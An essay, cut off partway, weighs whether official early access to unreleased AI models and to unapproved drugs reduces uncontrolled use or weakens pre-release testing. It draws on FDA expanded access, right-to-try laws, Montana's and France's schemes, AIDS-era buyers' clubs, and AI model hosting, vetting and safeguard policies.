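# Official early access to unreleased AI models: does it prevent uncontrolled use, and what does it do to testing?

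## What is an official route to something unreleased, and how could it act as a safety valve?

An official route to something unreleased is a permitted way to use a drug or an AI model before its general release, or without one. One such route in medicine is expanded access, also called compassionate use, under which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets doctors treat seriously ill patients, outside a trial, with a drug it has not approved for sale. Right-to-try laws let some patients seek unapproved drugs from the manufacturer without the FDA's permission. The expanded-access programme dates from 1987 and the federal right-to-try law from 2018, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*.

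AI developers now do something similar. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Some argue that official early access acts as a safety valve, because people who badly want an unreleased drug or model will get it somehow, and it is better that they do so where someone can watch. Others argue that early access weakens the testing that should come before release. Both arguments depend on what happens to a drug or model before the public gets it.

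### How a drug reaches patients

The FDA's *The Drug Development Process* describes how a new drug starts with laboratory and animal tests, which answer basic questions about safety. It then goes through trials in people, an FDA review of all the data, and monitoring once it is on sale. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to the human trials, the developer sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans before giving the drug to anyone. The FDA has 30 days to review them and can put the trial on hold, though it rarely does.

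Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people for several months and mainly establishes what dose the body can tolerate. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients for up to two years, but that is too few patients to show whether the drug helps. Phase 3 tests for a benefit in 300 to 3,000 participants over one to four years. It also provides most of the safety data, because rarer side effects may not appear in a smaller study. A developer needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies to sell the drug. The standard kind is the randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the treatment or a comparison so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment.

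Most drugs fail during trials. By the FDA's figures, about 70% move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25 to 30% from Phase 3, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. The right-to-try law opens a drug to patients once it has finished Phase 1, and roughly nine in ten drugs that get that far fail in a later phase. These are averages, and the drugs that doctors request may well be further along. Still, a patient who gets a drug early is often getting one that does not work, or does not work well enough. The worry about a withheld AI model is usually the opposite, that it works well enough for people to do harm with it.

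### How a model reaches users

Current AI models are very large networks of simple processing units, and their weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection between units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but the result is a file that anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run without the developer.

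OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, splits a model's path into three stages: research, when the model stays in a sealed-off environment; internal deployment, when staff use it under close monitoring; and external deployment. Test results help decide what protections the model needs before it moves to the next stage. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. Given suitable tools, Astra could find previously unknown security holes, even in well-defended systems, and work out how to attack through them largely on its own.

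The obligation came from OpenAI's own framework. AI developers face no general equivalent of the FDA's demand for two large trials, and they mostly decide for themselves when they have tested enough. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices law.

### Copies, accounts and safeguards

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a trained model is both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool, which does useful work. It therefore matters a great deal whether a developer gives people the model file or keeps it on its own servers and lets them send requests to it, either through a web page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests. Shevlane compares the hosted arrangement to a keycard that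 opens certain rooms of a building.

Once a model file is out, the developer cannot take it back, and nothing guarantees that the first recipients will keep it to themselves. A developer that hosts the model instead has far more control. It can require a login, watch what users do, shut out those who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Partial restrictions on a released model tend to fail. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Microsoft researchers published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not use the model at all or found substitute code online and had full use of it.

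Websites that host models can delete a file. Bengio and colleagues think this deters casual misusers, but determined ones find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add that decision-makers lose sight of who is using downloadable models and for what.

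Closing an account is only a partial remedy, however, because it stops new outputs but leaves the user with those the model has already produced. The user can train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have transferred strong capabilities this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

Safeguards are measures that block harmful uses, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its answers. They too are much easier to strip from a downloaded copy than from a hosted model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a less capable model answers in Fable's place on some risky topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes in response to harmless requests. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.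 A capability can therefore be unreleased either because the public cannot use the model at all or because safeguards block that capability in a model the public can use.

A developer that opens such a capability to only some people has to choose them. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), suggests that developers verify who their users are, as banks must do with their customers. Applicants might show identity documents and submit a statement of intended use for review, much as scientists submit protocols for risky experiments.

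### The two claims

The safety-valve claim holds that an official route lowers uncontrolled access, meaning use that the developer or regulator has not permitted or cannot see. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. Some people want the unreleased thing enough to get it by one means or another.
2. If a permitted way exists, a good share of them will take it and give up the other.
3. The route releases fewer people into uncontrolled use than it draws out of it.
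4. So opening the route lowers uncontrolled access.

Each premise can fail separately. If most people would have waited, there was little pressure to relieve. If the route is slow, costly or obscure, people may prefer their old supplier or never hear that they had a choice. *The changing landscape of expanded access to investigational drugs* (Bunnik, Aarts and van de Vathorst, 2017) found low uptake of expanded access in many countries, and attributed it to doctors who did not know of the option or feared the paperwork and liability, and to companies with little incentive to supply the drug. The argument also depends on somebody watching what happens inside the route, because otherwise people's use is still unobserved.

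The erosion claim is about testing:

1. General release should depend on good tests, and good tests need participants, time and a developer with a reason to wait for the answer.
2. An official route draws on the same participants and time, or gives the developer less reason to wait.
3. What people learn from early use does not make up for the loss.
4. So opening the route leaves general release resting on weaker tests.

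For drugs, the familiar worry is that early access will reduce trial enrolment. Patients who are certain to get the drug through expanded access may not want to join a randomised trial and risk being put in the comparison group. Bunnik and colleagues report this worry and give the usual answer, which is to reserve expanded access for patients who cannot join a trial. Many countries already require this. The rule is a good answer to the enrolment problem if doctors and regulators apply it strictly, but it helps less if the manufacturer no longer sees much point in finishing the trial.

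With AI, early users don't reduce the number of copies available to an external evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests the model. They may leave it less time, though, if the developer has promised them a date. Early use can also serve as a test. Bengio and colleagues note that releasing a model to progressively larger groups can expose flaws before everybody has it. Kembery and colleagues warn that too little access can also cause problems, because safety researchers need access to models to study them.

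The two claims do not contradict each other. A route could shrink the black market and damage the trials in the same year.

### Leakage, bypass and a simple test

Uncontrolled access can come from leakage or bypass. Leakage occurs when a partner, contractor or tester with official access lets others gain it. Bypass avoids the official route, through smuggled drugs, resold accounts or stolen credentials. Stealing a model's weights from its developer would be the most serious kind of bypass, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025.

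Let B be the number of people who use bypass before the route opens. Let s be the share of them that the route absorbs, and L the number of new people who get uncontrolled access through leakage. Afterwards the number of uncontrolled users is

(1 − s) × B + L

and this is smaller than B only if s × B is greater than L. The word "absorbs" has to be taken strictly. A company that gets a vetted account and keeps its resold one as well has not left B. A hospital that would otherwise have done without the drug was never in B, and its arrival tells us nothing about the valve.

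In an invented example, 1,000 people use a bypass before the official route opens, and 100 of them are malicious. Once it opens, 600 of the harmless users switch to the official route, but it also leaks to 50 new people, 20 of whom are malicious.

| | Before | Absorbed | Leaked to | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 900 | 600 | 30 | 330 |
| Malicious | 100 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| All uncontrolled users | 1,000 | 600 | 50 | 450 |

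The test has to be run separately for each group of users. Overall, the route absorbed 600 people and leaked to 50, so uncontrolled use fell by more than half. But it absorbed none of the malicious users, whose number rose from 100 to 120, so it fails the test for that group. Malicious users now make up more than a quarter of all uncontrolled users, up from a tenth.

The example removes 570 non-malicious users and adds 20 malicious ones, so total harm rises if a malicious user does more than 28.5 times as much damage as a non-malicious one (570 divided by 20). That ratio may not matter much for a smuggled drug, because the person who takes it bears most of the risk, but a malicious user could easily exceed it with a model that can break into well-protected computer systems.

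Vetting exists to turn malicious people away, so a route that vets well absorbs hardly any of them, and for that group even slight leakage outweighs the reduction in uncontrolled use. The route could still act as a safety valve indirectly. If 600 customers leave, some resellers may go out of business, and the malicious users who remain may be easier to spot. The formula leaves out this plausible effect, but it also leaves out the opposite possibility, that a well-publicised route advertises the capability and sends rejected applicants looking for another way in.

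The sum also depends on how long a leak lasts. If the route leaks through a shared account, L can fall again once the developer closes the account. If a copy of the weights leaks, L has no limit in size or duration, and no plausible number of absorbed users would make up for it.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would come from measuring uncontrolled use before and after an official route opened. It would also need a comparison with somewhere that had no route, since demand for a promising drug or a stronger model may be rising anyway. Researchers can't observe uncontrolled use directly, so they rely on traces such as customs seizures, resale listings and banned accounts. These traces are unreliable. For example, a developer that starts looking harder for misuse will ban more accounts even if misuse is falling.

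It would also help to know who takes the official route and what they did before. A route with many users relieves no pressure if those users would otherwise have gone without access. For AI, Kembery and colleagues found in 2024 that evidence on the risks and benefits of different kinds of access was generally lacking, and that much of the debate rested on theory.

Checking the erosion claim requires comparing testing with and without an official route. For drugs, that means looking at how quickly trials filled, whether they finished and whether they kept a proper comparison group. For AI, it means looking at how much time and access evaluators had, and whether a bad result could still delay or stop the release. That last point is the hardest to check from outside, because a developer can run every planned test and still find it very difficult to withdraw a model its partners already depend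 on.

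## How do patients get drugs that have not been approved?

Most people who take an unapproved drug take it in a clinical trial. Expanded access is for patients who can't join a trial because they live too far away, they are too ill to qualify, the trial is full, or there is no trial for their disease. The FDA used to grant exceptions informally, then created a formal programme under pressure from AIDS activists. A doctor, the manufacturer, the FDA and an ethics board must normally all agree to a request.

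### One patient's request

Suppose a woman has a cancer that approved drugs no longer control, and she reads about an experimental one. She can't apply for it herself. NYU Langone's *Working Group on Compassionate Use & Preapproval Access Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide by bioethicists and others who study these requests, explains that her doctor has to apply and be willing to give her the drug. Some doctors are unwilling. *Expanded Access and Right to Try* (Bodie, 2021), a report for the US Congress, says the doctor must first decide that she has no comparable or satisfactory alternative and that the drug probably poses no greater risk to her than the disease does.

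The doctor then asks the manufacturer for the drug. The FDA cannot make a company supply it, so the request ends if the company refuses. The FDA may never learn that the doctor asked.

If the company agrees, the doctor applies to the FDA. The FDA estimated that its old form took eight hours to complete and that the simpler one it introduced in 2016 takes 45 minutes. On the new form, the doctor can refer to information the company has already filed. FDA reviewers look at whether the treatment plan makes medical sense and whether the patient could join a trial instead. They have seen confidential results from the drug's trials, which the patient's doctor probably hasn't, and they sometimes change the plan. NYU Langone cites a study by Jarow and colleagues in which the FDA's comments led to revisions, such as a different dosing schedule or extra safety precautions, in 11% of 150 requests. The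 median review takes four days.

An institutional review board, the committee that protects people in medical research, also has to agree. One member can now approve access for a single patient, which used to require the full board. In a 2018 survey of 75 people who work with such boards, 56% said this review took a day or less, and 28% said it took two to five days.

The patient must give informed consent, so someone has to explain to her that the drug is unapproved, what its known risks are and how much is still unknown. The FDA's October 2025 guidance includes a model consent form, according to *Let It Grow* by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

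Once the patient starts treatment, her doctor has to report any serious and unexpected harm to the company and the FDA. The company also files annual reports, and a summary of outcomes is submitted when treatment ends. The company may charge her no more than the direct cost of providing the drug, and most companies charge nothing. She may still have to pay for scans and clinic visits.

In an emergency, when a patient needs the drug within hours, the FDA can give permission by phone and treatment can begin at once. The written request follows within 15 working days, and the doctor must notify the ethics board within five.

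### The conditions, and three sizes of programme

Besides the patient's need, the law requires the FDA to find that there is sufficient evidence of safety and effectiveness to support the use, and that supplying the drug "will not interfere with the initiation, conduct, or completion" of trials meant to support approval, in the wording Bodie quotes. The condition about interference with trials matters most for the erosion claim.

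Since 2009 the rules have distinguished three sizes of programme. The smallest is for one patient, an intermediate-size programme can take any number above one, and a treatment programme is for widespread use, usually when the drug is close to approval. No fixed number separates the larger two, but the FDA can ask a company to move a growing programme into the widest category. A programme for one patient has little effect on a trial, but thousands of patients could well affect it, and AGG advises companies planning such a large programme to show in detail how they will keep their trials on course.

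According to NYU Langone, one programme before the Covid-19 pandemic supplied more than 35,000 patients. During the pandemic, the Mayo Clinic ran one for convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood, that included over 100,000. The FDA's counts of requests are therefore a very poor guide to the number of patients, since one request may cover a single person or as many as 100,000.

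Organised programmes also tend to open late. *Availability of Investigational Medicines* (Puthumana, Miller and colleagues, 2018) covers 92 drugs that had an expanded-access programme and later won approval. The median programme opened ten months before approval, at the end of a development period of about six and a half years. For 64 of the 92 drugs, the programme opened within six months before or after the company applied for approval, when the large trials had usually finished or nearly finished. The study excluded drugs that failed, as well as unregistered requests and programmes, so it doesn't show how early the riskiest requests came. But it suggests that companies mostly offer access when they already have a fairly good idea that the drug works.

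### What the 99% figure measures

The FDA says yes to nearly everyone. In fiscal years 2012 to 2015 it allowed 5,697 of 5,753 requests, or 99%, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA struggles to react to ‘right to try’ laws*, which took the figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. The latest table in the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* runs to fiscal year 2023. Adding up its entries for drugs and biological products gives these totals for that year:

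| Programme | Received | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, not an emergency | 1,549 | 1,521 | 98% |
| One patient, emergency | 793 | 793 | 100% |
| Intermediate size | 41 | 35 | 85% |
| Treatment (widespread use) | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| All | 2,398 | 2,362 | 98.5% |

The FDA allows larger programmes less often. From 2019 to 2023 it allowed 313 of the 350 submissions for groups of patients, about 89%. The table doesn't include reasons, but a lower rate would be expected if the FDA takes the rule about interference seriously, because interference becomes likely with groups. Refusals are also more common at the FDA centre that handles vaccines, blood products and gene therapies. In 2023 it turned down 19 of the 192 new applications it received for single patients outside emergencies, while the centre for ordinary drugs turned down 8 of 1,326.

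These percentages cover only the requests that reach the FDA, which normally happens only after a manufacturer has agreed to supply the drug. If 1,000 patients asked for a drug, manufacturers agreed to supply 200 of them, and the FDA allowed 198 of those requests, the FDA's approval rate would be 99%, but just under 20% of the patients who asked would get the drug. Nobody knows the actual share of patients who succeed, because companies don't have to disclose how many requests they receive or refuse. Doctors may also hold back requests they expect the FDA to reject, which would raise its approval rate further.

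### From a constitutional claim to the Right to Try Act

The campaign to take the FDA out of the process began in court. Abigail Burroughs, a student with cancer, died in 2001 at 21 after trying unsuccessfully to get an experimental drug. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, the group argued that terminally ill patients with no approved options left had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed Phase 1 trials.

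A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Alliance in 2006. The full court reversed that decision in 2007, by eight votes to two, because the majority could not find such a right in the country's history and traditions. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2008. Legislatures could still create the right themselves, and campaigners turned to them next.

The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian policy and litigation group, wrote a model right-to-try bill. Colorado passed the first right-to-try law in 2014, and by spring 2018 some 40 states had one. The state laws could do little on their own while federal law still required the FDA's agreement. Some also let insurers deny coverage to patients who used them. Kearns and Bateman-House, two members of the NYU group, examined the first 32 laws and found that 16 let insurers deny these patients hospice coverage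 and four let insurers deny them health benefits altogether.

The federal Right to Try Act became law on 30 May 2018. Bodie explains that the Act removes the requirements for FDA permission and ethics board review, although a hospital can still insist on its own review. The Act also requires written informed consent but does not define it, and it exempts the treatment from the detailed federal consent rules that apply to expanded access.

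The manufacturer can still refuse to supply a drug, and the Act protects it from lawsuits over that decision. The Act also protects a company that does supply a drug, and it protects doctors and pharmacists unless they are reckless, grossly negligent or deliberately cause harm. As under expanded access, the company may charge only its direct costs.

To qualify, a patient must have a life-threatening condition, have exhausted approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. "Life-threatening" covers more people than "terminal", the word the FDA wanted. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, pointed out that many chronic conditions, such as diabetes, are life-threatening but manageable. The drug must have completed Phase 1 and still be in active development towards approval, and the FDA must not have put its trials on hold.

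Under expanded access, the FDA must find that supplying the drug won't interfere with clinical trials. The Act has no equivalent safeguard. A doctor certifies that the patient can't take part in a trial, but no official considers how the company's total supply to such patients might affect its trial. This hardly matters with a handful of patients, but it might with thousands.

The Act also bars the FDA from using a right-to-try patient's outcome to delay or count against the drug's approval, unless the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety or the company asks the agency to use it. If the FDA relies on the safety exception, it must give the company a written public-health justification. Under the Act, companies report serious harms once a year, while under expanded access they must promptly report harms that are serious and unexpected. The reporting rule the FDA proposed in 2020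 did not require companies to look actively for such harms, according to Pink Sheet's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule*.

In a closing section, the Act states that it "will not, and cannot, create a cure or effective therapy where none exists."

### Twenty-one drugs

Few companies have used the new route. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from May 2018 through 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024, the last year in the table. The total is 21, or fewer if the same drug appears in more than one period. The FDA did not use outcomes from any of these drugs when reviewing an application for approval, and no company asked it to.

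The table counts drugs, not patients. Companies have to tell the FDA how many patients they treated, but the law does not require the FDA to publish the number, and the agency has not done so. In April and May 2026, President Trump said that the law had saved thousands of lives. For its article *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, FactCheck.org, a project that checks politicians' statements, asked the White House for evidence and the FDA for a patient count, and got neither. The Goldwater Institute told FactCheck.org that patient privacy laws prevented the institute from tracking use. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, knew of "a handful of reported cases".

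### Why do so few people use it?

The law's critics say the FDA was not keeping patients from getting unapproved drugs. The agency allowed 99% of single-patient requests in fiscal years 2019 to 2023 (17,806 of 17,964), so removing it from the process could not change much. More than half of those requests came in the first pandemic year, but the rate is still close to 99% without that year. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, says companies refuse requests far more often than the FDA does.

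Critics add that even a company willing to provide its drug has good reasons to prefer expanded access. Alison Bateman-House of NYU told FactCheck.org that a company seeking FDA approval has no real incentive to avoid the agency when it gives patients its drug. The company may want to include a good result in its application, and if a patient does badly, it can point out that the FDA reviewed the treatment.

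Some supporters of the law now concede much of this. Singer (2026), writing from the libertarian Cato Institute in *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can’t They Use It?*, agrees with critics that there are barriers beyond the FDA. He says companies decline to supply unapproved drugs because of cost, liability and the chance that a bad outcome will complicate approval. But he attributes much of this caution to the FDA, since a company that needs a single agency's approval will avoid anything that might jeopardize it. He would end the agency's power to block drugs and let independent bodies, public or private, publish competing assessments of them, but he would not force companies to supply anything.

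The two sides are partly answering different questions. Fear of the FDA may help explain why a company refuses all requests. It can't easily explain why a company that agrees to a request would choose expanded access over right to try, because the Act gives it more protection from the FDA on this point, as well as protection from lawsuits. Here the critics have the better evidence. In a 2019 GAO survey of 29 manufacturers, which Bodie summarises, 19 said publicly that they would consider individual requests. Of those, 13 required a regulator to review the requests, so their policies ruled out right to try. Doctors also seem to prefer expanded access. In another survey, of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use right to try.

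The FDA stated in 2017 that it knew of no case in which harm reported under expanded access had prevented a drug's approval, and it has used data from expanded access patients to support several approvals. Some manufacturers told the GAO that they were still worried. This is understandable, because a reported harm could hurt a company even if the drug is approved. It could lead the FDA to pause a trial, or it could make the news.

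Bateman-House and Singer both acknowledge that the campaign helped by teaching people about expanded access. Singer also credits it with pushing the FDA to simplify its form. The timing fits, since the FDA proposed the short form in February 2015, within a year of Colorado's law. Requests also grew, from 1,757 in fiscal year 2016, according to RAPS (a society for regulatory professionals), to 2,398 in 2023. The campaign probably doesn't account for all of that increase, because the easier form and a growing number of experimental drugs would each have raised demand.

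### New routes through the states

Since then the right-to-try movement has pushed in two directions. The first is towards treatments designed for a single patient, for instance to correct that person's own genetic mutation. The 2018 Act does not cover such a treatment, because it can't go through Phase 1 in the usual way when there is nobody else to test it on. Oklahoma became the 18th state to pass a law for these cases, by the Goldwater Institute's count. The total may be 19, because a list that Deseret News (2026) published in June includes Utah, which the institute leaves out.

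A federal version followed on 8 June 2026. It would cover life-threatening or severely debilitating conditions and be voluntary for everyone involved (Office of Sen. Ron Johnson, *Sen. Johnson Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act*, 2026). In *Statement on the Right to Try for Individualized Treatments*, Lopez (2026) told Kentucky legislators that patients shouldn't need Washington's permission to try to save their own lives. There is also a practical argument that requiring a trial makes little sense for a treatment with one possible recipient. That argument doesn't rule out checking the treatment first, and expanded access already lets the FDA do so for products that have never been in a human trial.

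Montana has moved towards a market. Under the Montana Legislature's *50-12-104. Patient requirements* (2025), patients qualify if they have evaluated the approved options, have a health care provider's recommendation and documentation, and give informed consent. They don't have to be dying or to have tried the approved options.

Montana's final rules took effect in July 2026. *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (Hamzelou, 2026) explains that a company can pay $12,500 to apply to a review board once its drug has had preliminary testing, sometimes in as few as ten healthy people. If the board agrees, the company can sell the drug through licensed clinics at any price. Hamzelou expected the first clinic to open around the end of 2026. In September, MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana's new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported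 the first approval, and an investor with a venture in the state predicted that submissions would reach double digits within a year.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) points out that the board does the job the FDA does elsewhere. The draft rules called for at least four members, including a doctor, an ethicist and a researcher who understands outcome data, according to another firm, Duane Morris. *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* reports that members may have no conflicts of interest involving the clinics they review. However, each clinic sets up or hires its own board, so the board is less independent than a regulator. It is also unclear whether a state can permit such sales while federal law forbids selling an unapproved drug. When the 2018 Act passed, lawyers expected courts to settle such conflicts case by case.

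The federal Act left companies with little reason to supply a drug, because they may charge only their costs. Montana's scheme gives them a strong reason by letting them set their own price. The drawback is that this reason doesn't depend on the drug working, so the scheme will appeal most to companies that are in no hurry to test whether their drugs work.

### France pays, and asks for data

France's official route centres on the manufacturer's obligations. The current early-access scheme replaced an older system of temporary authorisations in July 2021. A company applies to the Haute Autorité de Santé, the public body that assesses the value of treatments. The drug must be for a serious, rare or disabling disease with no suitable treatment, the patients must be unable to wait, and the drug must look innovative. If it has no marketing authorisation yet, the French medicines agency must conclude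 that trial results support a strong presumption that it works and is safe.

In return, the company commits to applying for marketing authorisation by a set deadline and pays for data collection under a protocol that the authorities approve. Doctors record who receives the drug, how it is used, how patients fare and what side effects they suffer, and the company reports the results back at regular intervals. Public health insurance covers the drug in full. The company sets the initial price, but owes rebates and may have to repay part of the money if the price it later negotiates is lower.

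The purpose of American expanded access is treatment, and a company need not collect any data beyond safety reports. In the right-to-try law, Congress went further and treated outcome data as a threat to the company. France can't order a company to take part in its early access arrangement, but it can make taking part worthwhile by allowing early sales, and it requires data in return. Because all the patients receive the drug and there is no comparison group, these data can't establish its efficacy as a randomised trial can. They can reveal side effects and show how the drug performs in sicker patients than those the trials admitted.

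### What stops patients when the FDA doesn't

In the United States, access depends mainly on whether the manufacturer is willing to provide the drug, and it can have practical reasons to refuse. In the early stages, a company makes only enough of a drug for its small trials, and it can't tell how many requests will follow the first. At a small firm, the same few people may be running the trial, preparing the application for approval and answering desperate families. Seriously ill patients are also likely to suffer serious setbacks, and outside a trial it is very hard to tell whether the drug caused them.

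In the best-known case, in March 2014, the family of Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with cancer, asked the company Chimerix for an experimental antiviral drug to treat an infection he developed after a bone marrow transplant. Chimerix refused. Its chief executive argued that the company had to treat all such patients equally and must not delay an approval that would help hundreds or thousands of others. After a national outcry, the company reversed its decision within days and supplied the drug. The FDA had the power to permit the treatment all along. The company changed its mind because of publicity, which most patients can't attract and which is a poor way to decide who gets a scarce drug.

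The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), not the FDA, blocks access to one class of drugs. It holds that right to try excludes Schedule I substances, the most tightly controlled category, which includes the psychedelic compound in magic mushrooms. An executive order of April 2026 directed the FDA and DEA to set up a pathway for psychedelics, according to Foley's *Psychedelics and the Executive Order*. Reason's *This Arizona doctor is fighting the DEA for the right to try* (2026) reports that as of December the DEA had not relented, even for a Phoenix laboratory that has a federal licence to grow the mushrooms and has completed a trial in people with post-traumatic stress disorder.

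Access also depends on where a patient is treated. The FDA has run a telephone service since 2019 to guide any oncologist through the process, but Citeline's *Expanded Access* found that most cancer requests come from academic medical centres. A short form does not help a patient whose doctor has never filled one in or has no contact at the company. Bunnik and colleagues found similar obstacles in other countries.

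Most patients who fail to get a drug drop out before any official sees their names. They also have the most reason to look for it elsewhere, and no US agency counts them.

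## Did official access shrink the underground market in drugs?

Patients who can't get a drug officially have often bought it elsewhere. In several cases an official route later opened, but nobody seems to have counted the unofficial users before and after. The surviving evidence is estimates by the people who ran the market, warnings from regulators and accounts by individual patients. The fullest record comes from the AIDS epidemic in the United States.

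### Buyers' clubs and opened capsules

In the mid-1980s AIDS was almost always fatal and had no approved treatment. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), a history of AIDS research and activism, describes how patients and their friends organised their own supply of drugs. Couriers flew in drugs such as dextran sulfate from Japan, and groups called buyers' clubs sold them cheaply in big cities. By October 1987 one activist newsletter counted ten clubs in the United States, one in Vancouver and one in London. The clubs also shared information about treatments and steered customers away from outright quacks.

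The FDA mostly tolerated them. In July 1988 its commissioner, Frank Young, announced that people could import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. This made part of the trade lawful, but nobody monitored the people who took the drugs, so their use still counts as uncontrolled for the safety-valve claim.

Some patients enrolled in trials got around the rules. In the decisive 1986 trial of AZT, the first effective AIDS drug, 145 people received the drug and 137 received a placebo. Some participants pooled their pills so that everyone in the group would get some AZT. Patients in Miami opened their capsules and tasted the contents, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. After the manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, made the placebo bitter too, patients in Miami and San Francisco reportedly began taking their pills to local chemists for analysis.

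It is hard to say how common this was. Researchers told Epstein that blood tests had found AZT in few placebo patients. Paul Volberding, who led a later AZT trial in people without symptoms, called drug sharing "an incredibly small problem". But a blood test for AZT doesn't detect other drugs, and one man on placebo in Volberding's trial told a reporter that he was secretly taking dextran sulfate.

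Activists also ran their own trials. According to American Journalism Review, Martin Delaney, who directed the San Francisco group Project Inform, and his fellow activist Jim Corti moved from buying and selling drugs to testing them through a network of doctors and patients. In 1989 Project Inform gave Compound Q, a drug made from a Chinese cucumber, to 42 people in three cities, with no placebo group. Delaney thought the official study was too small and its doses too low. Two participants fell into comas. The FDA investigated the underground trial and then permitted it to continue. Delaney admitted in 1990 that getting answers took much longer than he had expected.

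### Delaney's argument and the reply

Delaney argued to the Infectious Diseases Society of America in 1988 that restricting access to drugs was ruining the tests of those drugs, and he published the argument the following year. Researchers had generally assumed that they had to restrict access to a drug to test it.

Delaney noted that a trial was often the only way to get a promising drug, so people joined trials to get treatment, whether or not they cared about research. Some lied or even paid bribes to get in. Once enrolled, they took other drugs on the side, shared pills to reduce the risk of getting only placebo, and left if they found out they were on placebo. Delaney warned that if this continued, valid AIDS trials would soon be impossible in the United States. He proposed giving patients another source of the drug. Fewer people would then volunteer for trials, but those who did would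 have reasons to follow the rules, such as altruism or free medical care.

Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral drug division, gave the standard reply in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, arguing that early, widespread availability of unproven drugs would slow or even stop controlled trials. Cooper said she felt for the individual patient, but she gave more weight to everyone who would later depend on the trial's results. She and Delaney spoke at a Harvard forum in October 1989. The Harvard Crimson's *Panel Discusses AIDS Drugs* (1989) reported Delaney's position there as "Let us decide what risks to take."

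Delaney was right that cheating damages a trial, but it mostly makes a drug that works look weaker than it is. If placebo patients take the drug and treated patients give some of theirs away, the two groups become more alike. The usual result is a longer trial or a good drug missed. Pill-sharing is much less likely to make a useless drug look effective, and AZT's benefit was large enough to detect despite it. When the 1986 trial stopped early, 19 people had died on placebo and one on AZT. Dropping out is more serious because the people who leave may be sicker or healthier than those who stay, which can bias the result in either direction.

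Neither of them knew how many participants had joined only because they had no alternative. If these were a minority, Delaney's remedy would make the trials more reliable, but if they were nearly everyone, it would leave the trials with almost no participants. A test soon came with ddI, a drug chemically related to AZT.

### Parallel track

Jim Eigo and other New York activists turned the argument into a proposal called parallel track. While a drug that had passed only Phase 1 went through its Phase 2 trials, the manufacturer would also give it free to patients who could not or did not want to join. In June 1989 Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, publicly backed the idea. He had shared the worry about enrolment, but now said of patients that there was no need "to hold a gun to their heads" to fill a trial.

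The policy was narrower in practice. The first drug it covered was ddI, in the autumn of 1989. According to Pink Sheet, a trade publication, the programme was for patients for whom AZT had failed and who were ineligible for the current trials. Patients who qualified for a trial but didn't want to risk being assigned to the comparison group were therefore still shut out. This protected enrolment but excluded some of the people Delaney had in mind, those with the strongest motive to cheat.

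A similar programme for ddC, another relative of AZT, opened in June 1990. It is the clearest example of an official route and an underground market operating at the same time.

### The ddC market

That same month, researchers presented early results from a trial that gave 56 patients AZT and ddC together. The patients were very ill, and their counts of the immune cells that the virus destroys rose sharply. The trial had no comparison group and was designed to find a safe dose. Many patients and doctors nevertheless concluded that the combination was the best treatment available.

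Underground laboratories could make ddC cheaply from common chemicals, and the buyers' clubs sold it. The director of a New York club estimated that as many as 10,000 people were taking it by late 1991. The Pharma Letter's *US FDA BANS COPIED ZALCITABINE* (1992) put the number of users at between 8,000 and 10,000 and the price of a month's supply at about $50. One San Francisco doctor said up to 300 of his patients were taking ddC.

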